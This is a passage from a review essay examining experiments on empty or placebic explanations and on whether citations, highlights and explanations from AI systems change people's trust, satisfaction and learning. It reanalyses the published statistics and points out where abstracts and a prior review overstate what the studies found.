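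The studies also differ in how much participants needed the machine's help, and again no one has varied this factor alone. People can recognise a dog without help, but they did little better than chance when judging hotel reviews on their own. Participants who read tweets judged each one before seeing the classifier's label, so they could rely on their own answer, whereas those judging hotel reviews saw the review and the prediction together.

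Researchers did test one difference, the classifier's accuracy, with mixed results. Nourani and colleagues found no sign that accuracy changed the effect of the highlights. In the tweet experiment, random highlights harmed trust more than faithful ones only with the classifier of middle accuracy.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Lai and Tan recorded how often people followed the machine, while the evidence that bad highlights lower trust comes mainly from questionnaires and estimates of accuracy. A cleaner test would use the same hotel reviews but teach half the participants which words tend to indicate a fake review before they see the highlights. If trust falls because people can see the mistakes, random highlights should raise reliance among the untrained participants and lower it, or at least raise it less, among the trained ones.

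## The same empty reason from a person and from a machine

A person gave the empty reason in the copying-machine experiment, while a program gave it in the software experiments described so far. None of those software experiments included a group that received the same reason from a person. When the results differ, the cause may therefore be the source of the reason, the task, the wording or the measure. To find out whether the effect carries over from people to machines, researchers need to vary only the source.

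Two ideas in communication research lead to opposite predictions. According to the first, known as "computers are social actors", people respond to computers mindlessly and treat them much as they treat other people, so an empty reason should work equally well from either source. The second is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume machines are more objective and precise than humans, and so judge their output differently.

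Eun-Ju Lee, a communication researcher at Seoul National University, described this conflict in *Minding the source* (2025), an interview edited by Lin and Chang. People rely on shortcuts most when they are thinking least, so mindlessness should make them treat humans and machines more differently. Lee proposed that people apply the machine heuristic only when they are paying attention to the source, which happens when something violates their expectations. If so, an empty reason should have the same effect from a person as from a machine until something surprises the reader. Lee said the model still needed testing.

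Three studies that seem to bear on this question look contradictory in Shymanski and colleagues' review of work on placebic explanations, but the original papers do not support that contradiction. According to the review, two of the studies found that an empty reason helped only when it came from a human, and the third found that it strongly increased agreement with an AI.

### Deleted comments on a news site

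Of the three experiments, only the one in *Something's Fishy About It* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared a human with a machine. Its 384 participants used a news website where a moderator, either an AI or a human, had deleted some of the readers' comments. The site gave no explanation for the deletions, a placebic one or a real one. Participants then reported how much they suspected political motives.

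The researchers also varied whether the remaining comments agreed with the participant's opinion. Someone who supports a new tax but finds only comments attacking it may conclude that the moderator deleted the supporters' comments for political reasons. If the remaining comments praise the tax, they have less reason to be suspicious and less need for an explanation.

Participants suspected the AI moderator more than the human one when the remaining comments went against their opinion, or when the site gave no explanation. A real explanation reduced suspicion compared with none, but only for the AI.

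Lee and colleagues report that the real explanation reduced suspicion of the AI. This is nearly the reverse of the summary by Shymanski and colleagues, in which placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but not AI ones. One possible reason is that suspicion of the AI started higher and so had more room to fall.

Among their main findings, they report no similar reduction from the placebic explanation for either moderator, which is weak evidence that it had no effect. If the groups were equal in size, 64 people saw each combination of moderator and explanation. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so the study would usually have missed a much smaller one.

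An empty reason may have affected another measure, how strongly participants believed that "AI is objective, neutral, accurate, and fair". When an AI moderated the comments, people believed this more if the remaining comments agreed with them, but this pattern appeared only when the site gave no explanation. Either kind of explanation, even the empty one, may therefore have made people's opinion of AI depend less on whether the result suited them. But the pattern could have been present in the other groups and too small to detect.

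When the moderator was human, participants believed more strongly in AI's objectivity if the remaining comments went against their opinion. Lee and colleagues suggest that people dissatisfied with the human saw AI as a possible replacement.

### Rules written by people and rules learned from data

*In AI We Trust?* (Liu, 2021) compared two kinds of machine. The 491 participants used a website that they believed was an AI decision-making system. The system followed rules written by people for some participants and rules it had learned from data for others. It either detected fake news or assessed personality, and it gave no explanation, a placebic one or a real one.

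Every explanation in Shymanski and colleagues' experiment came from a machine, and only the origin of its rules varied. Shymanski and colleagues write that placebic explanations reduced uncertainty and increased trust when they seemed to come from a human but not when they seemed to come from a machine. However, the experiment can't show whether people accept an empty reason more readily from a person.

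Participants felt less social presence, the sense of dealing with another social being, when the AI's rules were learned rather than written by people. According to Liu, this increased their uncertainty and lowered their trust. Explanations reduced uncertainty and raised trust, though by different mechanisms for the two kinds of AI. This result is consistent with the narrower claim that an empty reason helped only when people had written the rules, but does not establish it.

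The origin of the rules might plausibly matter because, if people wrote them, somebody presumably knows why the system labels a story fake, and an empty explanation may remind the reader of that. Learned rules are often unintelligible even to the people who built the system, in which case an empty explanation can't remind the reader of anyone who understands them.

The evidence for the mechanisms is weaker than the evidence for the differences between the groups, because Liu varied the origin of the rules, the explanation and the task, but not social presence itself. Another difference between the two systems, such as how competent they seemed, could have affected both social presence and trust.

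### Trophies and medals in blurred pictures

In *The Drawback of Insight*, Pias, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked roughly 225 US adults how far they agreed with a simulated AI's labels for 60 blurred pictures of objects. Of these labels, 48 were correct. When the AI gave no explanation, it stated only "This is a trophy". The placebic explanation added "because it looks like a trophy", and the real explanation added that the object had a gold-coloured cup and a white square base.

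The reasons and the errors came from an earlier group of 60 people, who had named the blurred objects and described what helped them do so. The researchers built the real explanations from the features these people mentioned most, and used their second most common answer as the wrong label, which made the mistakes easy to believe. For example, a picture of a trophy might come with the label "medal" and the reason that it was circular, gold and hanging from a ribbon.

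Pias and colleagues found that the effect of an explanation depended on the person who read it. Shymanski and colleagues cite this study as finding that placebic explanations strongly improved agreement, but Pias and colleagues report no such overall improvement.

The study used a ten-item questionnaire to measure two personality traits: neuroticism, the tendency to feel unpleasant emotions such as anxiety, and conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and disciplined. It measured comfort with technology by agreement with the statement "Operating and using everyday technology is easy for me". People who were high in neuroticism or low in comfort agreed with the AI more when it gave no explanation than when it gave either kind of explanation. Among people low in neuroticism, the type of explanation made no difference. If explanations reduced agreement in one group and didn't change it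 in the other, they were unlikely to raise it much overall.

Comfort with technology and neuroticism changed how much the presence of an explanation affected agreement, but hardly changed the effect of its content. For each extra unit of comfort with technology, the effect on agreement rose by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale for the placebic explanation and by 0.27 for the real one. For each extra unit of neuroticism, it fell by 0.15 and 0.13 points, respectively. The paper's title attributes the loss of agreement to detailed explanations, and the researchers suggest that too much information may overwhelm some people. But the placebic explanation, "Because it looks like a trophy", contains no detail that could overwhelm anyone, and it went with about the same loss of agreement. The readers who agreed less may have disliked the extra text, or an AI that tried to justify itself.

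The evidence for these patterns is modest. Pias and colleagues predicted the results for real explanations but made no prediction about placebic ones, and neither placebic result would remain statistically significant after correction for the six combinations of trait and explanation in their analysis. They also used a single question to measure comfort with technology. Their participants take paid studies online, so probably few of them found everyday technology hard to use. The findings about low comfort may therefore depend on a small number of participants.

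The researchers recommend that AI systems give no explanations to users with high neuroticism and low comfort with technology. That would make sense only if more agreement with the labels were better. But a fifth of the labels were wrong, and the reported analysis doesn't separate agreement with correct labels from agreement with wrong ones. People who agreed less after reading an explanation may have rejected correct labels or caught more of the mistakes.

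### Why the three results do not conflict

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| Experiment | Sources compared | What the system did | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Human and AI | Deleted comments | Suspicion of political motives |
| Liu | AI with human-made or learned rules | Detected fake news or assessed personality | Uncertainty and trust |
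| Pias and colleagues | AI only | Labelled blurred pictures | Agreement with labels |

The two findings would be compatible even if an empty reason had reduced suspicion only for humans and increased agreement with an AI classifier. Someone can suspect a moderator's motives without doubting its accuracy, and can agree that a blur is probably a trophy without trusting the program that labelled it. However, neither finding appears in the papers that supposedly reported it.

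The three studies don't show that people accept empty reasons only from humans, or that they accept them from both humans and machines. Only Lee and colleagues compared the two sources directly, and their clearest result concerns a real explanation rather than an empty one.

### Whether the source still matters

*Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a study of job applications, gives that result some support. It compared rejections by an AI or a human, with or without an explanation. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were with an explanation than without one.

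| Rating | Gain for the AI | Gain for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Fairness of the process | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Interpersonal treatment | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Willingness to recommend | 0.37 | 0.19 |

An explanation improved the AI's ratings more than the human's on all four measures, and brought the AI roughly level with a human who gave no explanation. The sample was 921 people. If the four groups were separate and about equal in size, the AI's extra gain is more than two standard errors from zero for the fairness of the outcome and for interpersonal treatment, but not for the other two measures. No group received a placebic explanation, so these gains combine the effect of getting any explanation with the effect of what it said. An empty sentence might have been enough to show applicants that the AI had considered them, or it might have insulted them.

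In other settings, the difference in how people judge humans and machines may be fading. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet from either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label did not significantly affect how credible, objective, biased or accurate people found the source or its claim. A difference appeared only in a later analysis of people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic. Jung and colleagues propose that people notice whether the source is human but no longer judge it differently.

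With about 117 people per label, the study could easily have missed a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. A tweet also matters less to its reader than a job rejection does. Liu and Lee and colleagues published their results before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people who now use chatbots every day may react differently to a reason from an AI.

### What a decisive experiment would hold constant

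A better test would show everyone the same decisions on the same screen and vary only the named source (human or machine) and the explanation (none, placebic or real), giving six groups.

It is hard to keep the wording the same for a person and a program, because some reasons make sense from only one of them, such as "because I have to make copies" from a person or "because the algorithm calculated it" from a program. Even a sentence that suits both may mean different things. A person who says that a blurred shape "looks like a trophy" is describing an experience that the listener might share, but a reader may wonder what it means for something to look like a trophy to a program.

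Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *When an AI Says It Is False*. They told 291 US adults that either a human or an AI had flagged social media posts as false. According to the Bellisario College of Communications at Penn State, one version referred to information that contradicted the post, another pointed to suspicious wording, and a third gave no explanation. People understood the evidence-based version better than the wording-based one, but it was also more likely to make them think that an algorithm lacks human judgement. Researchers would therefore need to ask a separate group beforehand whether the placebic sentence seemed equally natural and equally empty from each source.

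They would also need to state the same accuracy for the human and the machine, because people may otherwise assume one is better at the task. For moderation, they should control whether the outcome suits the reader, as Lee and colleagues did. They should record both reported trust and reliance, and check that participants remember who gave the reason. Adding a machine that follows human-written rules, as in Liu's experiment, would help separate the effect of who made the rules from the effect of who applies them.

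As with small and big favours at the copying machine, the important quantity is an interaction, the effect of an explanation's presence for the human minus its effect for the machine. With 64 people per group, the average in Lee and colleagues' study, a study has an 80% chance of detecting this difference only if it is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, it would need about 350 people per group, or 2,100 in all.

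The comparison also depends on empty reasons having an effect when a person gives them. At the copying machine, the person giving the reason wanted a favour and stood waiting for an answer, whereas a moderator or classifier explains a decision it has already made. If an empty reason from a human moderator had no effect either, the most likely explanation would be that the effect is limited to requests, and we would learn little from the experiment about whether people treat machines differently.

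## Lessons on retirement benefits: equal satisfaction, unequal learning

If an explanation meant to teach succeeds, people should make better decisions even after it is removed. Shymanski and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study of US retirement benefits. It had 189 participants, over six times as many as the diet-app study that used the same three conditions.

### Choosing when to claim

Americans can start claiming Social Security, the state pension, at any age from 62 to 70, and those who wait get larger monthly payments. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, someone who starts at 70 gets 77% more per month than someone who starts at 62. Suppose a person could get $1,000 a month from 62 or $1,770 a month from 70. By 70, the early starter has collected $96,000. The late starter then gets $770 more each month and catches up after about 125 months, soon after turning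 80. Waiting is therefore better than claiming at 62 for someone who will live to 90, but not for someone who will die at 75.

Participants saw invented people with stated lifespans and chose each person's claiming age with a slider. Some scenarios involved married couples and were harder because one spouse may be entitled to benefits based on the other's earnings. A public online calculator supplied the correct answers.

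Each of the three groups had 63 people, who practised on ten scenarios with a limit of seven and a half minutes. After each answer, everyone saw the best age and how many years off they were. Two of the groups also got a message from an "AI agent", although the researchers had written all the messages themselves. For a single person who should wait until 70, the placebic message was:

> "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual."

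The real explanation for the same case was that the person "has a long lifespan, so they should file later" to get larger monthly payments. Both messages are consistent with the answer already on the screen, but only the real one gives a rule that people can apply to someone else. Length alone doesn't explain why it was more persuasive, since the placebic text is longer in the published examples for couples.

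Participants then made 18 choices across ten new scenarios without messages. For each choice, they earned a bonus that fell by a quarter of its maximum value for every year of error.

### The empty messages did not teach

The table shows the average error in years, so lower numbers are better.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Test | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |
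| Improvement | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

On the test, the presence of an explanation made people's answers 0.18 years less accurate, while its content made them 0.53 years more accurate. The effect of content is statistically significant (p = .0025) and amounts to about 0.6 standard deviations. Still, nobody had mastered the task. Someone who left every slider at 66 would have been off by at most four years on any answer.

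The real explanation's advantage over no explanation on this measure fell just short of significance (p = .073), partly because the test sets a stricter standard when it compares several groups. On bonus pay, the real explanation did significantly better than both the placebic explanation (p = .0075) and no explanation (p = .036).

The two measures can give different results because participants earned nothing for a choice that was four or more years off. Someone who makes one perfect choice and one that is eight years off has the same average error, four years, as someone who is four years off both times, but the first person earns half the available bonus and the second earns none.

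Most of the real group's lead had already appeared during practice. The group may have learned the rule from the first few messages, but it may also have started out slightly better. Random assignment makes a large head start unlikely, and a test before practice would have measured any head start.

Shymanski and colleagues also found in equivalence tests that the placebic group performed the same as the group without explanations on error (p = .036) and bonus pay (p = .001). They used generous margins of half a year of error and a tenth of the maximum bonus. Error was only 0.35 years lower with the real explanation than with no explanation, which is less than the half-year difference they had treated as too small to matter.

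The confidence intervals are better evidence that the empty messages taught nothing useful. The 90% interval for error, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 0.1 years better than no explanation to almost half a year worse. Any benefit was therefore probably much smaller than that of the real explanation. The interval includes larger harms than benefits, and any harm may have come from the practice time spent reading the messages.

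Other research on the same subject also suggests that people can learn from useful content. *Vignettes Improve Social Security Savvy*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes an experiment in which some people watched or read a conversation about the trade-off between claiming Social Security early and claiming late. They answered more than 90% of true-false questions about the program correctly, compared with 78% for people who saw no conversation. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the conversation's content from the effect of being shown a conversation at all, but the poor results of the placebic messages make it less likely that just having something to read produced the gain.

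### How equal the satisfaction was

The abstract of *Beyond Satisfaction* states that users found placebic and real explanations equally satisfying, but the survey supports this for only one of its three ratings.

Each rating was the average of a person's answers to three statements on a seven-point scale. "Satisfaction with practice" covered how well the practice had prepared them for the test, "satisfaction with agent" was mostly about enjoyment, and "explanatory power" covered whether the messages had helped them understand the scenarios. The equivalence margin was half a point. The differences in this table are estimates from the published statistics.

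| Rating | Real minus placebic (points) | p for a difference | p for equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with practice | about 0.3 | .451 | .253 |
| Satisfaction with agent | about 0.05 | .843 | .048 |
| Explanatory power | about 0.4 | .091 | .416 |

Only satisfaction with the agent passed the equivalence test, and it barely passed. It would have failed with a margin of 0.4 points or after a correction for running three tests. Just one of the three statements used to measure satisfaction mentioned the explanations. The other two were about whether people had enjoyed the agent and working with it, and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it.

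Explanatory power, the rating most relevant to the quality of an explanation, was somewhat higher for the real explanations. A study with groups of 63 would fail to detect a true difference of that size more often than not. People may well have noticed that the real explanations were more helpful, though the groups differed more clearly in their test scores than in their ratings.

Shymanski and colleagues argue that the practice rating also supports their claim of equal satisfaction, because the rating depended on performance. People who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice (r = −0.39 between error and satisfaction). But that correlation doesn't make the two groups equally satisfied. If real explanations improve performance and better performance makes people more satisfied, then real explanations increase satisfaction indirectly.

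The correlation is also some evidence that the practice rating measures learning. People answered the survey after a test that had shown them their errors and earnings, so they had good evidence of how well the practice had prepared them. Ratings of explanatory power had a similar correlation with error (−0.32), but satisfaction with the agent, the rating that best supports the claim of equal satisfaction, had almost none (−0.07).

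The researchers also predicted that people would be more satisfied with an empty explanation than with none. They could test this only on the practice rating, since people who never saw the agent couldn't rate it. The placebic group was not significantly more satisfied (p = .61). Its average was probably about a quarter of a point higher, so a modest benefit is possible, but the study gives no good evidence for one. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that other features of the practice may already have satisfied people. Seeing the correct answer every time may be one of them.

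### Forks and pins

The same researchers had already run a smaller experiment with chess puzzles, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. They recruited people on Mechanical Turk who said they knew the rules of chess, and taught them two tactics. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

Participants practised on up to ten puzzles and then tried five more without help. Each puzzle required two correct moves. When someone made a mistake during practice, a computer agent recommended the right move, with or without a reason. A typical placebic reason was "This move is the most advantageous", whereas the real explanation for the same puzzle was that the move "forks the king and rook with your pawn".

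The score for each attempt combined accuracy and speed:

score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds would get the same score, 0.129, as someone who took four moves and 15 seconds, so quick guessing could make up for mistakes.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

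People given the real explanation did significantly better on the test than those given the placebic one (p = .024), but not significantly better than those given no explanation, much like the error results in the retirement study. The chess evidence is weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts for being unfinished, taking over five minutes or containing more than ten mistakes. They discarded similar shares from each group, so the exclusions did not obviously favour one of them. But the exclusions removed the failures, so the scores can't show whether explanations helped more people solve the puzzles. An explanation that turned failures into slow successes could even have lowered its group's average.

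During practice, the placebic group scored higher than the group without explanations (p = .024). Shymanski and colleagues think the empty reasons gave people confidence in the agent and in themselves. If so, people may have followed the recommended moves more readily and then done worse when the recommendations stopped. This is the closest either experiment comes to showing that an empty reason increases reliance, but the paper doesn't report how often people followed the agent. Another possible cause of the higher practice score is the display. When an explanation appeared, the screen blurred everything except the newest message, which may have made people notice the recommendation next to it.

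Empty explanations did not raise satisfaction in the chess study. This was a more direct test than the retirement study because all three groups had an agent to rate. Satisfaction with the practice (p = .504) and with the agent (p = .851) did not differ significantly between groups, and the group without explanations may even have been the most satisfied. Participants also rated the real explanations no higher for explanatory power. The researchers suspect that the interruptions annoyed people.

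These results contradict the paper's abstract, which presents the experiment as demonstrating that "most explanations, regardless of quality or correctness, will increase user satisfaction". The data did not support this prediction, as the paper's discussion section acknowledges, but they don't refute it either. About 30 people per group answered the survey, and a study of that size would often miss a difference of half a standard deviation.

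### Feeling competent and being competent

Even a real explanation doesn't always teach much. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 628 people chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional characters. They did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without an AI's help, then five more alone. Some of those with help read ordinary reasons for the AI's choice, and others read contrastive explanations, which compared that choice with the one a layperson would probably make.

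Adjusted for initial performance, accuracy on the final tasks was 32% for people who had worked without AI, 39% for those who had read ordinary reasons, and 47% for those who had read contrastive ones. Only the contrastive explanations improved accuracy significantly over no AI, although the ordinary reasons may have helped a little. This suggests that people learn most from explanations that address what they are likely to get wrong. The retirement messages may have worked because they stated a simple rule that most participants did not know.

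People were poor judges of how much they had learned. Those who read ordinary reasons felt significantly more competent than those who worked without AI, even though their gain in skill was not significant. Buçinca and colleagues gave another group contrastive explanations only after they had chosen for themselves. This group learned significantly more than people without AI but felt no more competent, perhaps because the explanations contained criticism of their answers. Among everyone who had AI help, learning and perceived competence were uncorrelated.

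### Why satisfaction can't stand in for trust

Neither of Shymanski and colleagues' experiments measured trust. In the retirement study, people made each choice before they saw the correct age, so they had no advice to follow or reject. They also had little reason to doubt an answer presented as correct. The results therefore don't show whether an uninformative explanation would make someone more willing to follow an algorithm's pension advice.

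Shymanski and colleagues assume that satisfaction, trust and confidence usually go together, but acknowledge that people's responses on these measures may sometimes differ. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) found such a case in *Perceived System Predictability*. They showed 200 people examples of how a program classified the mood of short sentences, then asked them to predict its answers for new ones. Some people saw a heatmap or bar chart of how much each word had counted.

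The two displays contained the same information, but people who saw heatmaps found the program more predictable than those who saw bar charts (p = .010). The heatmap group also trusted it less than people who saw bar charts (p = .005) or no explanation (p = .004). The type of display had no significant effect on how well people actually predicted the program's answers.

Higher trust also did not indicate better understanding. In a statistical model that accounted for the other ratings, people who trusted the program more made fewer correct predictions. Schuff and colleagues did not vary trust directly, so this doesn't show that trust made people less accurate. Some people may have trusted the program because they hadn't noticed its faults, such as mishandling negation.

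## Irrelevant and invalid citations in AI answers

Chatbots that search the web usually attach links to their answers. A citation is a short justification that offers a particular source as the reason to believe a claim. The justification is empty if the source is about something else and false if the source doesn't exist.

Readers often can't tell that a citation is irrelevant until they open the link or read its address. Someone who reads that a meal is best "since it was calculated by the algorithm", however, can tell from the sentence itself that it explains nothing. An irrelevant citation is therefore more like the random highlighting in hotel reviews, which few readers could recognise as random, than like a circular sentence.

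*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) offers two reasons why a citation might raise trust even if nobody checks it. One draws on the philosopher Annette Baier, who linked trusting someone with not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a mechanic to repair a car unsupervised. A citation gives readers a way to monitor the chatbot, and having that option may reassure them. The other is social proof, people's tendency to go along with what others seem to endorse. A citation suggests that someone besides the chatbot vouches for the claim. Either mechanism could work just as well when the source is irrelevant, if the reader doesn't check it.

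### Citations taken from other people's questions

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers' software cut them to at most three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a number that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

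The relevant citations were the top results of a Google search for the answer's text. The search ran after ChatGPT had written the answer, so even these citations didn't show where the answer had come from. The random citations came from other participants' questions, so an answer about the Moon might cite a page about mortgages. The search also made people in the citation groups wait slightly longer for their answers, and the delay could have affected their trust.

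The researchers used a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. Having a citation was worth +0.394 points of trust, and having a random one instead of a relevant one was worth −0.268. Random citations therefore came out ahead of no citations by

0.394 − 0.268 ≈ 0.13 points.

On these figures, the effect of a citation's presence is 0.13 and the effect of its content is 0.27, so content accounts for about two thirds of the gain from a relevant citation.

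The paper's raw averages suggest that including citations had a somewhat larger effect than the two coefficients imply. Answers with citations averaged 8.14 and answers without them 7.73, a gap of 0.41. Given that 87 of the 197 people who saw citations saw random ones, the coefficients imply a gap of only about 0.28. If the true gap is 0.41 and random citations did 0.268 worse than relevant ones, random citations added about 0.26 points compared with no citations.

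The abstract says that the rise in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but the paper never compares all answers with random citations to all answers without citations. The standard error of that difference would be roughly 0.11 if every rating were independent, so a gain of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. But each person gave ten ratings, and some people are more trusting than others. If ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.18, and even a gain of 0.26 could be due to chance. With the same adjustment, the benefit of relevant citations would still be significant (p ≈ .01), but the penalty for random ones would not (p ≈ .07).

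The paper's only direct comparison is between answers whose random citations participants had checked, which averaged 7.55, and answers without citations, which averaged 7.73 (p = .38). This isn't a fair test of the abstract's claim either, because participants may have checked the answers they already doubted. The data are compatible with a small gain from random citations but don't establish one.

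### How often people checked

Participants checked citations in only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. This count is generous because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least once. People who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check than people who saw one (59 of 101 against 24 of 96), though a mouse is also more likely to cross one of five numbers by accident. Participants trusted answers with five citations hardly more than answers with one (8.17 against 8.10).

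People trusted an answer less when they had checked its citations. Ding and colleagues interpret this as support for Baier's view, since people who distrust an answer would be expected to check it more. Alternatively, people may have lost trust because of what they found. Participants decided when to check, so the correlation can't separate these explanations.

People checked so few citations that it is hard to see how random ones could have lowered trust by 0.27 points on average. If only people who looked could react, trust in each checked answer would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But trust in checked answers with random citations averaged only about 0.6 points lower than trust in cited answers in general. Checking a random citation also had no significant effect on trust in later answers. Most of the apparent drop probably has another cause, such as chance differences between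 the 87 people who saw random citations and the 110 who saw relevant ones. If so, irrelevant citations may have affected trust about as much as relevant ones did among people who didn't look.

### One bad link in an answer

A much larger experiment supports that possibility. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and tested 4,927 US adults. For nine search queries, participants read answers taken from the AI summaries that Google shows above its results. One group of 785 saw the answers with clickable links, and another of 814 saw the same text without links.

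Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, on seven-point scales. The trust score was the average of these ratings, with the bias rating reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Comparison | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links against no links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad link against all valid links | −0.021 | −0.008 |
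| Broken links only | −0.021 | −0.024 |
| Irrelevant links only | −0.009 | +0.042 |

Links raised trust by a tiny amount, less than a tenth of a point or roughly 0.08 standard deviations. Li and Aral repeatedly shuffled people between groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. This gave a p of .030, so the effect is probably real.

To test invalid links, the researchers replaced one link in the answer to each of seven queries. They used a broken link for five of these queries and a working but irrelevant one for two. They left out the remaining two queries because Google's own citations for those answers were already faulty. Each participant in the links group saw three answers with a bad link and four without.

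A bad link made no significant difference to trust (p = .408 in a shuffling test). Based on that test, the true effect probably lies between −0.07 and +0.03 points, so any loss from a bad link was probably smaller than the estimated gain from having links at all.

But that evidence comes mostly from broken links. For irrelevant links, which are the closest to an empty reason, the standard error was 0.066 points, so the true effect on trust could be anywhere from about −0.14 to +0.12 points. That is much wider than the whole benefit of having links, so we can't tell from this experiment whether readers care if a working link is relevant.

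The experiment also had no group that saw only bad links. According to the abstract, links raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated", but the experiment tested whether trust falls when one link in an answer is bad. People might still trust an answer supported entirely by invented sources more than one without links, but nobody in the experiment rated such an answer under controlled conditions.

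Participants seem to have opened few links. Those whose answers had links spent about six seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. Even if all the extra clicks were on links, they would have opened about one link for every three answers. Participants spent the most time on their first query, but those whose first answer contained a bad link did not trust that answer significantly less (p = .75).

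### Three topics out of nine

Links significantly increased trust on only three topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy to fight inflation. They had no significant effect on trust for gun control, immigration, taxes on the wealthy, universal healthcare, adult vaccine schedules or the harms of climate change. A separate test showed that the effect varied by topic. Firm existing views may explain why links didn't significantly increase trust on guns and immigration, but they would not explain the same result for vaccine schedules.

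The result for inflation is worrying because the links raised trust in an answer that was partly wrong. Google's answer included policies for fighting deflation, the opposite problem, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes. One of the cited articles was about seven ways governments fight deflation, which was a clue to the mistake.

Links had a larger effect on people without a college degree than on those with one, on people outside the technology industry than on those in it, and on Democrats than on Republicans. How often people used AI made no significant difference to the effect.

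### Google's account of how its answers work

Another 812 participants saw no links but read a short explanation of how the AI summaries work, adapted from Google's own. It said the system supports its output with high-quality web results, and that this helps reduce inaccuracies and invented claims. It also listed limitations, such as bias and misinterpreting sources.

The text gave real information about the system but none about any particular answer, so reading it would not help someone tell which of the nine answers to believe. A citation is at least presented as support for one particular statement, whether or not it supports it.

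On average, the text changed trust by −0.011 points and willingness to share by +0.011. Neither difference was significant, overall or for any of the nine topics. This counts against the idea that any explanatory text makes people trust an AI more, at least when they read it once before they start. But the favourable and unfavourable parts may have cancelled each other out. A version that listed only the advantages would have tested this.

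The text did seem to have an effect in some groups. People who had never used generative AI reported more trust after reading it and were more willing to share the answers, and people without a college degree were also significantly more willing to share them. But Li and Aral examined many subgroups, and only about 125 people who read the text had never used generative AI, so these results need to be replicated.

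### Votes from people with their own questions

In these experiments, the researchers decided which citations people saw. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead analysed about 12,000 votes from March to May 2025 on a public website where visitors ask whatever they like. Two anonymous AI models answer the same question using web search, and the visitor can vote for the better answer.

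They used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of each AI model from its wins and losses. To this they added differences between the two answers, such as the number of citations:

log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

The researchers put the difference in citation counts on a standardised scale and estimated a β of 0.209. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, the one with a one-unit advantage on that scale would win about 55% of the time. The effect was largest for questions that asked for analysis and was not significant for requests for practical guidance, such as how to fix a bug.

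To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model label each cited page in about 800 conversations as supporting the claim it was cited for, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. People checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones, and it was not significant for contradicting ones.

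The near-tie resembles the copying-machine result for small favours, but the citations were not assigned at random, and the researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational. Longer answers also won more votes (β = 0.334), and they have room for more claims and more citations of every kind. A model that searches more widely may write a better answer and also pick up more irrelevant sources. Voters could then favour answers with more irrelevant citations because of the writing or the information, even if the citations didn't influence them.

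The "irrelevant" category was also broad. Some of these citations accompanied connections that the AI had made up, but others led to loosely related pages or to pages whose content differed only slightly from the claim. A reader might reasonably have found these pages useful. Citations in this category are therefore a milder problem than the random citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

After the researchers accounted for the number of citations, voters slightly favored answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow and slightly disfavored those that cited Wikipedia. Some voters may have judged sources by their names without opening them. Or the answers that cited Wikipedia may have been worse because it was a poor source for those questions, such as one about recent sports news.

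A preference for more citations can lead people to choose a less accurate model. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared models on news questions and found that citation rate was not a reliable sign of accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate, at 84.7%, but the third-highest accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate, at 97.8%, but ranked fifth in accuracy, at 85.0%.

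### Source icons on a screenshot

The strongest reason to doubt that citations do much for trust comes from Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026). In *When Should I Trust This?*, they showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about snake plant care, simple physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw an incorrect one. Some saw source icons below the answer, others saw various signs of the AI's confidence, and a control group saw only the answer.

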